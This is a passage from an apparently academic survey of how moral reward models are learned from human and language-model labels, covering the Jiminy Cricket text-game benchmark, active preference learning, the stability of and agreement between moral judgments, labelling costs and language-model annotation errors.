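A reward model that uses the two baby features would apply the penalty throughout the room and avoid this mistake. It would still fail on new cases, such as a baby lying awake and quiet. Training an agent on the model's rewards makes such failures more likely to matter, because it favours unlabelled cases that the model scores too highly.

The usual remedy is to keep labelling as the agent changes. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a comparison method of this kind as a baseline. Each new run of the agent produces new questions, and the answers update the reward model. The labels therefore stay relevant to the agent's current behaviour, but the designer needs labellers throughout training.

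### Jiminy Cricket: labelling the rules of the world

A simulated world allows another solution, because a designer can label the code that produces events instead of the events. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) did this in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* for 25 text adventure games that Infocom made in the 1980s. The player types commands such as "open door" and reads what happens. The games contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects, which combine in far too many ways to label one at a time.

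A group of graduate and undergraduate students learned the programming language Infocom used to write the games. They spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code and marking the lines that produce morally relevant events. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder gets 3, theft gets 2 and attempted theft gets 1. The label applies whenever the marked line runs, regardless of which actions led to it.

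Hendrycks and colleagues needed such labels because the games' own points are a poor guide to morality. In expert playthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. But they used the labels only to test agents, because few real designers could obtain such dense feedback. Agents usually get stuck early in a game, so to cover more of each game in testing, the researchers also started them 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through an expert's route. With these extra starting points, a baseline agent encountered 240% more distinct labels.

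To steer the agents, the researchers trained a separate classifier on ETHICS, a dataset of short everyday scenarios with moral labels. Their baseline player, CALM, uses the language model GPT-2 to propose commands and reinforcement learning to choose among them. Before each choice, the classifier scores how immoral a sentence such as "I open the door." is. If the score passes a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the estimated value of the command, which in effect bans it. The researchers call this an artificial conscience. They also tried a moral reward, giving the agent −0.5 for each action the classifier flagged, and repeated both methods with the correct labels in place of the classifier.

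| Player | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among CALM's commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| NAIL, which follows hand-written rules | 2.59 | 0.88% |
| CALM without moral guidance | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with −0.5 reward, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| CALM with ban, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with −0.5 reward, correct labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| CALM with ban, correct labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
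| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Immorality is the total seriousness of the harm done to others in an episode. The classifier's ban reduced it by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives 64%, but its figures don't support that. About half of the average reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and immorality rose in three games.

The gap between 1.90 and 0.13 shows how much the classifier missed. It answered only 63.4% of a hard set of test questions correctly. It also saw only the command, not the situation. This let it judge every command in every game, but it ignored most of what distinguishes one case from another. For example, it gave "I take the lamp" the same verdict whether the lamp belonged to the player or to someone else.

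A ban worked better than a moral reward from the same source, but the comparison is uneven because the penalty of −0.5 is small, and an agent may accept it to gain points. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a reward can reflect an action's consequences, whereas the classifier judges the command before the agent acts.

These results date from 2021, when GPT-2 was already an old model, and agents that complete under 4% of a game meet few of its hard choices. Later work uses the same games with different agents. *Stay Moral and Explore* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports better task performance and less immoral behaviour than earlier methods in various games. *Ethics in Action* (Li, Devidze and colleagues, 2024) objects that a fixed score for each action leaves out the moral value of the situations the action leads to. *Patronus* (Sagar) replaces the single moral score with five, using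 a language model to relabel the games.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Few designers can label the source code of the world their agent will act in, so most have to choose which cases to ask people about. With a small budget, choosing cases at random often produces redundant comparisons, according to *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025). Active learning instead uses the answers so far to choose the next question.

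The coverage term suggests a simple rule, which Zhu and colleagues describe: ask about the two options whose difference the earlier comparisons cover least. In symbols, choose the pair with the largest value of

$$(\phi_A-\phi_B)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi_A-\phi_B)$$

After 99 comparisons about sleeping babies and one about crying babies, this value is 100 for another question about a crying baby and about 1 for another about a sleeping one. The rule can therefore locate the gap without any new answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) goes further and gives a problem-specific guarantee on the number of labels, which it presents as the first of its kind.

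Earlier demonstrations can also help decide which questions to ask. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations in which a person shows a robot arm how to carry an object, such as a mug of coffee. The person may take care to avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to somebody nearby. A standard method treats the demonstrations as reliable on both points, then uses its early questions to correct what it wrongly inferred about distance from people. The paper's method identifies the neglected features, discards what the demonstrations imply about them, and focuses its questions on them. In simulation, the true reward of the behaviour it ranked highest was 13.0% above the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% above after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

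They then tested the method with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task. In some conditions, participants saw a message naming the feature to focus on. Both the better questions and the message significantly improved the learned reward. However, the researchers had given the system the correct list of neglected features, which it would have to guess in practice.

The message has a drawback for moral rewards, which often depend mainly on how features are weighed against each other. In simulation, people who attended only to the neglected feature gave no information about how to balance it against the others. When only one feature was neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then fell. One participant in the human study was unsure how much weight to give the feature relative to everything else. A designer who tells people to think only about waking babies can't learn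 how many comforted babies would justify waking one.

Good results on most tasks can also hide large failures. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests an active method with simulated labels on 12 control tasks. The method matched or beat the others on most tasks, but it performed so badly on two that its average over all 12 was worse than when the same method asked random questions.

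### When active choice fails on moral questions

An active method chooses each question based on the answers to earlier ones, so misleading answers harm it more than they harm random questioning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that answers to moral questions are especially likely to mislead. People may still be working out what they think during the first few questions, they may reason in a way that the reward model can't represent, and their answers to hard cases vary.

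They simulated people with each of these problems and had them answer between 5 and 50 comparisons, chosen either by one of two active methods or at random. Each option had between 3 and 15 features. In a study of kidney allocation, for example, a patient's features included the years already spent waiting and the number of elderly dependents. One active method chose the comparison closest to a tie under the current model. The other, a Bayesian method, tracked the range of plausible preferences and chose the comparison expected to narrow it most.

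When a simulated person's preferences changed completely partway through, the Bayesian method recovered with five features, overtaking random questioning within 20 more comparisons on average. With ten features, both active methods did no better than random questioning after the change, and sometimes did worse. Their earlier questions had refined estimates of preferences the person no longer held.

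The active methods also helped less when people's reasoning didn't fit the model. The simulated learner assumed a weighted sum, but some people followed if-then rules, such as favouring anyone over 50 regardless of exact age. In these cases, the active methods did about as well as random questions or worse when there were few features, and the Bayesian method was marginally better after 30 comparisons when there were many. The advantage also shrank as the features left out more of the information people used. Keswani and colleagues cite arguments in moral philosophy that the weight of one consideration can depend on the others, in which case no weighted sum of separate features would be right.

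The effect of noise depended on its source. If people had stable preferences but sometimes made mistakes when two options were close, the Bayesian method still did best, in one setting after only 20 comparisons. If their weights varied from question to question, active learning gave almost no advantage. Active methods tend to choose close pairs, and in Wenbin Wu's experiments with reversed labels, errors on the closest pairs did the most damage. Keswani and colleagues' result is more encouraging, but it applies to people who know what they value and sometimes make mistakes.

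All these people were simulated, so the results show what would happen if moral preferences behaved in these ways, not how often they do. A designer could choose some questions at random throughout and repeat a few early ones later to check whether the answers have changed.

### Getting more from each answer

Designers can also get more information from each answer, for example by showing people more options. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends asking for the best of a larger set when human labels are scarce, and using smaller sets when a language model can supply many labels cheaply. However, the paper understates the extra effort. It says that finding the best of N options takes log₂N pairwise comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of eight takes three rounds and seven comparisons. For a moral reward,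 the designer also needs to know whether the other seven options are acceptable or terrible, which the choice of a winner doesn't show.

Another way is to spread comparisons over time so that they don't repeat one another. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tests agents that learn from comparisons alone, first with every possible comparison and then with far fewer. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, two versions of the method kept 98% and 100% of their final score with about 1.5% of the comparisons. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they kept only 83% and 64%. Comparing all the options at every tenth step did better than comparing one random pair at every step, because little changes in ten steps. Skipping steps is riskier when learning a moral reward, because waking a baby takes a single step and a labeller who looks at every tenth step would miss nine such moments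 in ten.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people why they prefer an option. They use the answers in two ways. People compare individual features as well as whole options, and the reward model learns from both through a combined loss:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{options}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}}$$

People also say which features mattered to their choice. The method treats the other features as irrelevant and swaps their values between the two options to create new comparisons with the same answer. Suppose someone prefers an empty square to one with a sleeping baby and mentions only the baby, but the squares also differ in lighting, floor covering and distance from the window. These three features can be swapped in seven different combinations, which gives eight labels including the original.

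In tasks about choosing mushrooms and flights, this approach needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward than labels on whole options alone did, and in a user study it didn't significantly increase people's effort. The eight labels aren't independent, so if the person forgot to mention something that mattered or clicked the wrong option, the mistake affects all eight. The method also assumes that features contribute separately, an assumption that Keswani and colleagues question for moral judgments.

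People's reasons for their preferences may matter most for safety. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares types of feedback after equal amounts of human time, because a comparison takes longer to give than a simple label. After 20 minutes, agents trained on comparisons performed considerably better than agents trained on simple labels. But comparisons alone had no obvious effect on safety, measured by how often the agent ended up on the grass. After 40 minutes, only a method that also used people's justifications stood out. Comparisons taught the task efficiently but gave people no explicit way to express a safety requirement. A moral requirement could get lost among other preferences in the same way.

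The largest reductions in labeling come from specifying the general structure of the reward at the start. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* does this for vision-language models, which can score an agent's progress from images. Stating the structure once replaced between about 670 and 13,500 human comparisons, depending on the environment. In Finding Milk, a designer does the same by specifying that a baby matters equally wherever it lies. If that statement is wrong, the error affects every case.

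### Learning one person's values

A designer can also reduce the number of labels by learning the values of one person instead of a whole population. *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) does this with HuMAL, an algorithm that learns personal values as a person and an agent work together. The researchers tested it on Jiminy Cricket with simulated and real human feedback. With a small amount of feedback, HuMAL improved task performance and reduced immoral behaviour in various games, and it could adapt to different people's values.

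This suits an agent that acts for its trainer and affects nobody else. But moral questions usually involve other people, and a single trainer is a sample of one from that population. If half the population condemns an act, one person's verdict, counted as 0% or 100%, misses the population's share by 50 percentage points. Having the same person label more cases doesn't reduce that error.

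## How people give ethical feedback and how reliable it is

Researchers usually ask several people about each case rather than relying on a single trainer. They can't measure the reliability C of the labels directly, because moral questions have no answer key. They can measure consistency (whether a person gives the same label when asked again) and agreement (whether different people give the same label). A designer also wants validity, which means the label matches what the people concerned would say on reflection. Labels can be consistent without being valid, for example when someone misreads the question the same way every time.

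### From instructions to a dataset

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) checked the moral labels in Jiminy Cricket's source code against the judgments of people who could see the events in context. Five people labeled each of 210 game states picked at random from those with such a label.

Each label comes from a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who is paid an average of $8 an hour. The worker first plays a short tutorial game and reports which room a suitcase is in, to show that they know how text games work. They then read a transcript of the action they will label and the 15 turns before it. In one transcript, from the game *Ballyhoo*, the player crosses a circus tightrope and takes a balloon, and the worker also learns that the player is looking for a kidnapped girl.

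The worker summarises the events in two or three sentences and decides whether the player's actions are morally salient (matter morally at all). If they are, the worker ticks one or more of four boxes (good for others, good for self, bad for others, bad for self), rates the severity of each from 1 to 3, and explains why. The form has no "undecided" box. The instructions say that there is no right or wrong answer but also include the original Jiminy Cricket severity scale, so workers' ratings partly reflect that scale.

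The workers judged 81% of the 210 situations morally salient. Every situation already had a label in the code, so in the other 19% the code flags something that workers who read the whole scene did not think mattered morally. The check can't measure how many morally important events the code labels miss. The workers matched the code 67% of the time on whether an action was good or bad, 50% when they also had to match on who was affected, and only 24% when they had to match on severity too. Ammanabrolu and colleagues therefore left severity out when they scored agents, although including it did not change their main trends.

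Researchers then have to merge the labels, usually by majority vote. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) had three annotators judge each item and used the majority label where there was one. It treats that label as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth, and keeps the full range of reasons the annotators gave. If a dataset stores only the majority label, a reward model learns the same thing from a 3–2 vote as from a 5–0 vote.

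### Whether people agree with themselves

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, people answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in a new order each time. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the responses of the 52 who answered at least 300 questions.

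In one of the repeated pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependents and has waited three years. The patients also differ in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. Patient A got 53% of all answers and patient B got 47%.

People departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on the three pairs that nearly everyone decided the same way, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three contested pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people, they did so 10% of the time on the only contested pair. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, but its tables support 10% to 14%.

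These figures understate how often two answers from the same person conflict. Someone who chooses patient A 16 times and patient B 4 times departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but two of their answers picked at random differ 34% of the time. For the contested pairs in the larger study, the reported averages and spread imply that two answers from the same person differ about 20% of the time.

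Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found a similar rate of reversal in judgments about sacrificing one person to save five. They asked 288 people to rate six such acts on a seven-point scale, then asked them again six to eight days later. On average, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. More than half the people reversed at least one judgment.

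Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. Conflicting answers therefore limit C, the share of answers that are correct. If two answers to the same question conflict one time in five, at least one answer in ten is wrong, so C is at most 90%.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to confirm each choice, and people went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. For the pair described above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Answers were least stable when the weights people gave to the patients' features made the two patients nearly equal. This is a problem for a reward model, which needs answers to close cases to learn where a person's preference switches.

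To test whether some changes were genuine changes of mind, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same questions a third time, assuming that a change made for a reason should last. But people who had changed a judgment once were more likely to change it again. Those who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind made only about 19% of the reversals.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Many of the more stable people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their choices alone don't show whether they were getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or working out what they cared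 about, which would favor the later ones. A reward model trained on a person's own answers mispredicted their other choices 16 percentage points more often for the least stable people than for the most stable.

A labeller may not notice when a recorded choice isn't theirs. Wenbin Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and 91% of these swaps went undetected. Some people praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a label records what the person thinks. The result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because people couldn't see the two answers side by side when explaining their choices, and the topics were mostly not moral.

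Researchers sometimes respond to unstable labels by keeping only the clear ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again 59% of the time, not far above chance. The researchers then tested their models only on comparisons with a strong preference. This filtering is reasonable for chatbot answers, but for a moral reward it would remove most of the dilemmas.

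### Whether people agree with one another

Raw agreement between labellers can mislead, because people who mostly give the same label will often agree by chance. Researchers therefore report a corrected figure, usually called kappa (κ) or alpha (α), of roughly this form:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The statistic α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The workers who labelled the game transcripts agreed in 83% of pairs on whether an action was good or bad, yet α was only 0.30. This can happen when one label is much more common than the other. If every worker calls 86% of actions bad, two of them will agree 76% of the time even if neither reads the transcript, and 83% is only 30% of the way from 76% to 100%.

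In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas. Pairs of annotators agreed on which action was preferable about two-thirds of the time, with κ between 0.32 and 0.36. When the same annotators judged what would benefit the person described in the dilemma, κ was 0.92. They evidently read the dilemmas carefully, so inattention can't explain most of their disagreement about what to do. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), on the public "cancelling" of people, reports a similar though smaller gap, with α at 0.50 for stance and 0.22 for moral acceptability.

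Training labellers can raise agreement. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five annotators marked whether each of 150 passages contained moralising speech. The three experts, who had worked with the project's definition of moralising for at least a year, agreed with one another more than the other pairings did. Such training helps when the designer's definition is the right one, but if labellers are supposed to report their own moral views, it may only teach them to report the designer's.

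Agreement also depends on how the designer asks. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 dialogue items, each with two possible chatbot answers. The students rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better answer or said that neither was better. Two students judged each item, and they made the same choice 59% of the time when choosing directly and 54% of the time when the researchers inferred the choice from their ratings. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.40 and 0.38, so comparisons were not clearly more reliable than ratings.

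A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two students matched each other. Only about a quarter of the items that sharply divided students in one format also did so in the other. A designer who removes "ambiguous" cases may therefore be removing some that are ambiguous only in the format used.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also inferred labels from language models with up to 8 billion parameters, based on how predictable the two answers were under each model. Agreement between models was 0.75 or higher, well above agreement between people, but the models agreed only moderately with the students. The items on which models disagreed had less than 7% overlap with those on which people disagreed. Larger models agreed more with people, and today's leading models are far larger, so the gap may have narrowed. The students also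 judged general quality rather than morality.

### Disagreement as noise or as a difference in values

Suppose 100 people judge whether the robot in Finding Milk may wake one sleeping baby to comfort three crying ones, and 60 say no and 40 say yes. If one answer is correct and the minority is mistaken, a majority vote is a sensible way to find it. But if the two groups weigh the babies' interests differently, neither is mistaken, and the designer should preserve the disagreement. The designer could train a reward model to predict the share of people who object, or learn a separate reward for each group.

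The choice changes what the robot does. Suppose waking the baby also saves two moves, worth two points, and the designer multiplies the moral reward by c = 3. A "yes" counts as +1 and a "no" as −1.

| How the designer treats the split | Moral reward for waking the baby | Net gain from waking it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −1 | −1 | Leaves the baby asleep |
| Average of all labels | −0.2 | +1.4 | Wakes the baby |
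| Bradley-Terry fit to all labels | −0.41 | +0.78 | Wakes the baby |
| Separate rewards, and both groups must gain | −1 and +1 | −1 and +5 | Leaves the baby asleep |

With a majority vote, the penalty is just as large when 51 people object as when 99 do, and it becomes a bonus if two of those 51 change their minds. The average changes gradually as opinions shift, but it may reflect a compromise view that nobody holds. Separate rewards preserve both views, though the designer still has to choose a rule for combining the rewards. The rule in the table gives each group a veto, which could stop the robot from doing almost anything if the designer distinguished enough groups.

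One reason to treat disagreement as noise is that people often contradict themselves. Another is that an agent must act even when people disagree. Some evidence for treating it as pluralism comes from *Moral Safety in LLMs*, where annotators agreed about who would benefit but not about what was right. If a minority holds the same view in every case, majority voting will overrule it every time, whereas random mistakes would put different people in the minority from case to case.

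Asking the same people again helps distinguish noise from differences in values. If each of the 100 people had a 60% chance of objecting on any given day, a person's two answers would match only 52% of the time. If 60 people always objected and 40 never did, the answers would always match. In the kidney pair that split 53 to 47, people's two answers matched about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from pure noise. So roughly three-fifths of the variation that a majority vote would discard came from differences between people that lasted through the study, and the rest came from people changing their answers.

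People can disagree persistently even when they share the same values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that labellers may understand the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem. The remedy is to improve the question rather than learn a separate reward for each person.

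Their main objection, which applies to both sides of the dispute, is that some people have no opinion on a question but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey researchers have documented such "non-attitudes" since the 1960s. In a position paper with experiments on two existing datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In the baby example, suppose 30 of the 100 people have no view, and 27 of those 30 say no. Without the 30, the vote is 37 to 33 in favour of waking the baby.

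Removing inconsistent labellers from a dataset may make people seem more certain than they are. In the kidney studies, people were most inconsistent in close cases and took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones, so some inconsistent labellers may be those who see most clearly that a case is hard. A safer way to screen labellers is to repeat some questions with obvious answers, since someone who contradicts themselves on those is probably not paying attention.

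Disagreement among people is still a problem when a language model supplies the labels. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' judgments of real-life dilemmas with people's, and finds that models match people where most people agree but fail to reflect the range of views where they don't. A designer who uses a model's labels may lose much of the minority view before combining them.

### What limits the number of human labels

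Quick comparisons cost little. People took an average of 8.5 seconds to answer each repeated kidney pair in the larger study, which comes to just under 3 cents an answer at the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid in 2025. Slower tasks and discarded answers raise the price. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong paid $1 for each round of six dilemmas, or about 17 cents a rating. They later excluded many participants, so each usable rating cost about 24 cents if the excluded participants were also paid.

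Labels cost more when workers have to read context first. If a worker needs five minutes to read a game transcript, summarise it and label it, each label costs 67 cents at $8 an hour, and five labels for one game state cost $3.33. The 5.2 million labels needed for Finding Milk when babies can lie anywhere would cost about $150,000 at the price of a kidney comparison, and about $3.5 million at the price of a transcript label. These figures exclude platform fees and the researchers' time.

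Checking people's consistency and attention also leaves fewer questions for new cases. In the larger kidney study, 14 of the 60 questions in each session were repeats or attention checks, and the other 46 were new cases. Researchers also discard work that fails their checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments, about 16%.

It is also hard to keep participants to the end of a study. Only 29 of the 82 recruits in the larger kidney study finished all 600 comparisons, even though these take less than an hour and a half in total, at 8.5 seconds each, and were spread over two weeks. In the 2025 study, only 132 of the 1,410 participants completed all five sessions with valid answers. Those who stay are probably more conscientious than those who leave, so the measured reversal rates may be lower than those of labellers in general.

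Experts are even scarcer. Labelling the Jiminy Cricket code took trained students six months. The kidney studies used members of the public who had no stake in the decision. Both research teams warn that doctors might answer differently, and Boerstler and colleagues add that kidney patients might too.

The people who are easiest to recruit may not represent those the agent will affect. Among the 71 workers who labelled the game transcripts, 66% described themselves as liberal or moderately liberal and 27% as conservative or moderately conservative. In the study of sacrificial dilemmas, 95% of participants were British. If 70% of liberals and 40% of conservatives condemned an act, and the relevant population were evenly divided between them, 55% of that population would condemn it. A pool with the transcript workers' political mix, leaving out those in neither group, would give 61%. By the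 earlier formula, even an unlimited number of labels from that pool would be about as informative as 63 from a representative sample. Weighting each group's answers by its share of the population would correct this if the designer recorded people's politics and the few conservatives in the pool answered as other conservatives would.

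## How language models produce ethical labels and where they err

The quality of a language model's labels depends on how the designer words the question and on what the model learned in training. Mistakes from either source tend to recur across labels.

### From a situation to a label

A language model works on text, so the designer first has to put the situation into words. In Finding Milk, a short program can turn the robot's coordinates into sentences. The designer then states a moral principle or theory, lists the options and asks for an answer in a fixed format. For the robot beside a sleeping baby, the prompt could read:

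> A household robot at (3, 2) is fetching milk from (7, 7). A baby is asleep at (4, 2), the square to the robot's right. The square above the robot, (3, 3), is empty. Entering a sleeping baby's square wakes the baby.
>
> Principle: do not cause distress that you could easily avoid.
>
> For each move, give the probability from 0 to 1 that it is morally acceptable. Return only JSON with the keys "right" and "up".

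The model might return `{"right": 0.05, "up": 0.98}`, and a program would store these numbers as labels on two state-action pairs.

Each part of the prompt affects the labels. This description leaves out whether a crying baby lies further to the right, and if the program always leaves that out, the labels never reflect it. The principle in the prompt matters too, because waking one baby to reach three crying ones might be acceptable under a theory that adds up everyone's welfare. If the designer names no principle, the labels depend on whatever the model's training favours.

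A designer can ask the model for a verdict, a score, a probability or a choice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) shows the model two situations and asks only for the number of the morally worse one. A designer can also skip the written answer and read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) turns survey questions into prompts and derives moral scores from these probabilities.

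A probability that the model writes out, like the 0.05 above, is a less direct measure and may be only weakly related to how often the model is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence with its accuracy on 39 hard science questions. The rank correlation was 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the sample was too small to rule out a correlation of zero.

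Finally, the designer repeats the question, checks the answers, and combines them into one label by majority vote or averaging. The same prompt can produce different labels because models usually choose each word partly at random.

### Relabelling Jiminy Cricket on five moral foundations

Sagar followed these steps in 2026 to build MFT Patronus. Its five moral scores for Jiminy Cricket are based on Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into pairs of virtues and vices: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, and sanctity/degradation.

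The labeller was Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model with 14 billion parameters. For each morally relevant event that the students had marked in the games' code, the prompt included the nearby text and the students' description. The model scored each pair of event and virtue 1 if the event upheld the virtue, −1 if it violated it, and 0 if the two were unrelated. Sagar ran the model three times with different random seeds and took the majority label.

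This design makes the task easier because the students had already found the morally relevant events, and the model only had to classify them. It is also cruder, since each pair gets a single number and an act that harms one person to protect another can't count as both harm and care.

Sagar measured agreement between the runs with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that, like κ, corrects for chance agreement. The table also gives each label's share of the 767 virtues and vices that the model identified in five games.

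| Label | Agreement between runs (AC1) | Share of all virtues and vices |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.85 | 63.5% |
| Cheating | 0.93 | 14.2% |
| Degradation | 0.95 | 8.0% |
| Subversion | 0.94 | 5.9% |
| Care | 0.98 | 4.0% |
| Betrayal | 0.99 | 1.7% |
| Fairness | 0.98 | 1.3% |
| Loyalty | 0.99 | 0.7% |
| Authority | 0.99 | 0.7% |
| Sanctity | 1.00 | 0.1% |

These figures look excellent, but the rarest labels have the highest agreement, and this follows largely from the statistic. For a yes-or-no label, AC1 puts chance agreement at 2π(1−π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. Suppose two runs each find loyalty in 1% of events, but never in the same event. They still agree on 98% of events, because both answer "no" almost everywhere. Chance agreement is about 2%, so

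$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.98 - 0.02}{1 - 0.02} \approx 0.98$$

although the runs never agreed on a single loyal act. On the same data, κ would be −0.01. Sagar chose AC1 because κ can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates, but with labels this rare, neither figure is a good guide on its own. The prompt also instructed the model to use 0 when uncertain, which probably raised agreement and made the rare labels rarer.

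To check validity, Sagar personally rated 150 randomly chosen labels. Although the model's labels agreed almost perfectly between runs, Sagar found 29 of the 150 entirely wrong (19.3%), slightly disagreed with 15 (10.0%) and fully agreed with 106 (70.7%). One person's opinion is a weak standard, and rating the model's labels instead of labelling the events afresh may have favoured the model.

Some of the errors followed patterns. The model sometimes counted damage to an object, such as a skeleton, as harm and sometimes ignored it. When guards injured the player, it credited the player with respect for authority, although the player hadn't chosen to submit. Harm's large share may be partly due to the games, since most of the marked events involve hurting somebody, but Sagar also found that the model tended to fall back on care and harm.

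### How a warning message became a virtue

The most damaging labelling error occurred in the game *Enchanter*. When the player tries to enter a dangerous area, the game blocks the move and prints a warning, for example about quicksand. The model consistently labelled this event as care, even though the warning comes from the game and the player has only tried to do something reckless.

Sagar used the labels to adjust Q, the agent's estimate of how much reward each command will bring:

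$$Q' = Q - 10\sum_i w_i\,(\text{vice}_i - \text{virtue}_i)$$

The sum runs over the five foundations, and the weights wᵢ set how much each one matters. With equal weights of 0.2, a harm label lowers a command's value by 2 and a care label raises it by 2. The mislabelled warnings therefore encouraged the agent to walk towards danger. The evaluation used the same labels, so it counted each attempt as virtuous.

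Across all five games, the Patronus agent with equal weights scored 0.07 for virtue per 1% of a game completed, compared with 0.01 for CALM, both without moral guidance and with the ETHICS classifier. Without *Enchanter*, the virtue scores of all three agents fell to almost zero. Sagar also trained agents with weights based on surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. The moderate agent appeared the most caring, with an average care score of 2.65, but its score was 0.0025 without *Enchanter*.

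The reduction in vice depended less on *Enchanter*. Without that game, the agent scored 0.02 for vice per 1% completed, compared with 0.06 for unguided CALM and 0.07 for CALM with the classifier. It also completed almost as much of the five games as unguided CALM, 6.29% against 6.55%. But the agent was steered and scored with the same labels, so the result mainly shows that it avoided what Qwen3-14B called a vice. Scoring the agents with the students' original labels would have been a more independent test. The agent also had the label of the state each command would lead to, whereas the classifier judged only the command.

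### Why repeated answers can agree and still be wrong

Sagar's three runs used the same model, prompt and text, so they shared any mistake that came from these. Voting across them could remove only errors that varied with the random seed.

Researchers can measure how often a model is consistently wrong by asking it questions with known answers. Ding used graduate-level science questions with four options. Participants in a graduate course asked models from the 2025 GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of these consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was this consistent on 62% of the questions, and 36% of its consistent answers were wrong.

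Newer models showed a similar pattern in a smaller test with 48 questions and ten answers to each. Claude Opus 4.7 was highly consistent on 88% of the questions and wrong on 36% of those. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions it answered consistently.

In every comparison, GPT-4.1 models were more often correct on questions they answered more consistently, but the relationship was weak, and weakest for the largest model. Moral labels may behave differently from answers about chemistry, but a designer who keeps only the labels on which all runs agree has no answer key to check whether they do.

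### How closely models match human judgments

Models from 2025 often gave the same verdict as people on short, clear cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compared three of them with human majorities on 500 items selected from the ETHICS dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority on 88.9% of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%.

The models look about as good as people when compared with the 88.1% agreement between two human annotators, but this comparison favors the models because it is easier to match a majority than an individual. With three yes-or-no labels per item, 88.1% pairwise agreement means the average annotator matched the majority about 94% of the time, counting their own vote. The five annotators also shared a broadly Central European background, so their majority may not represent people elsewhere.

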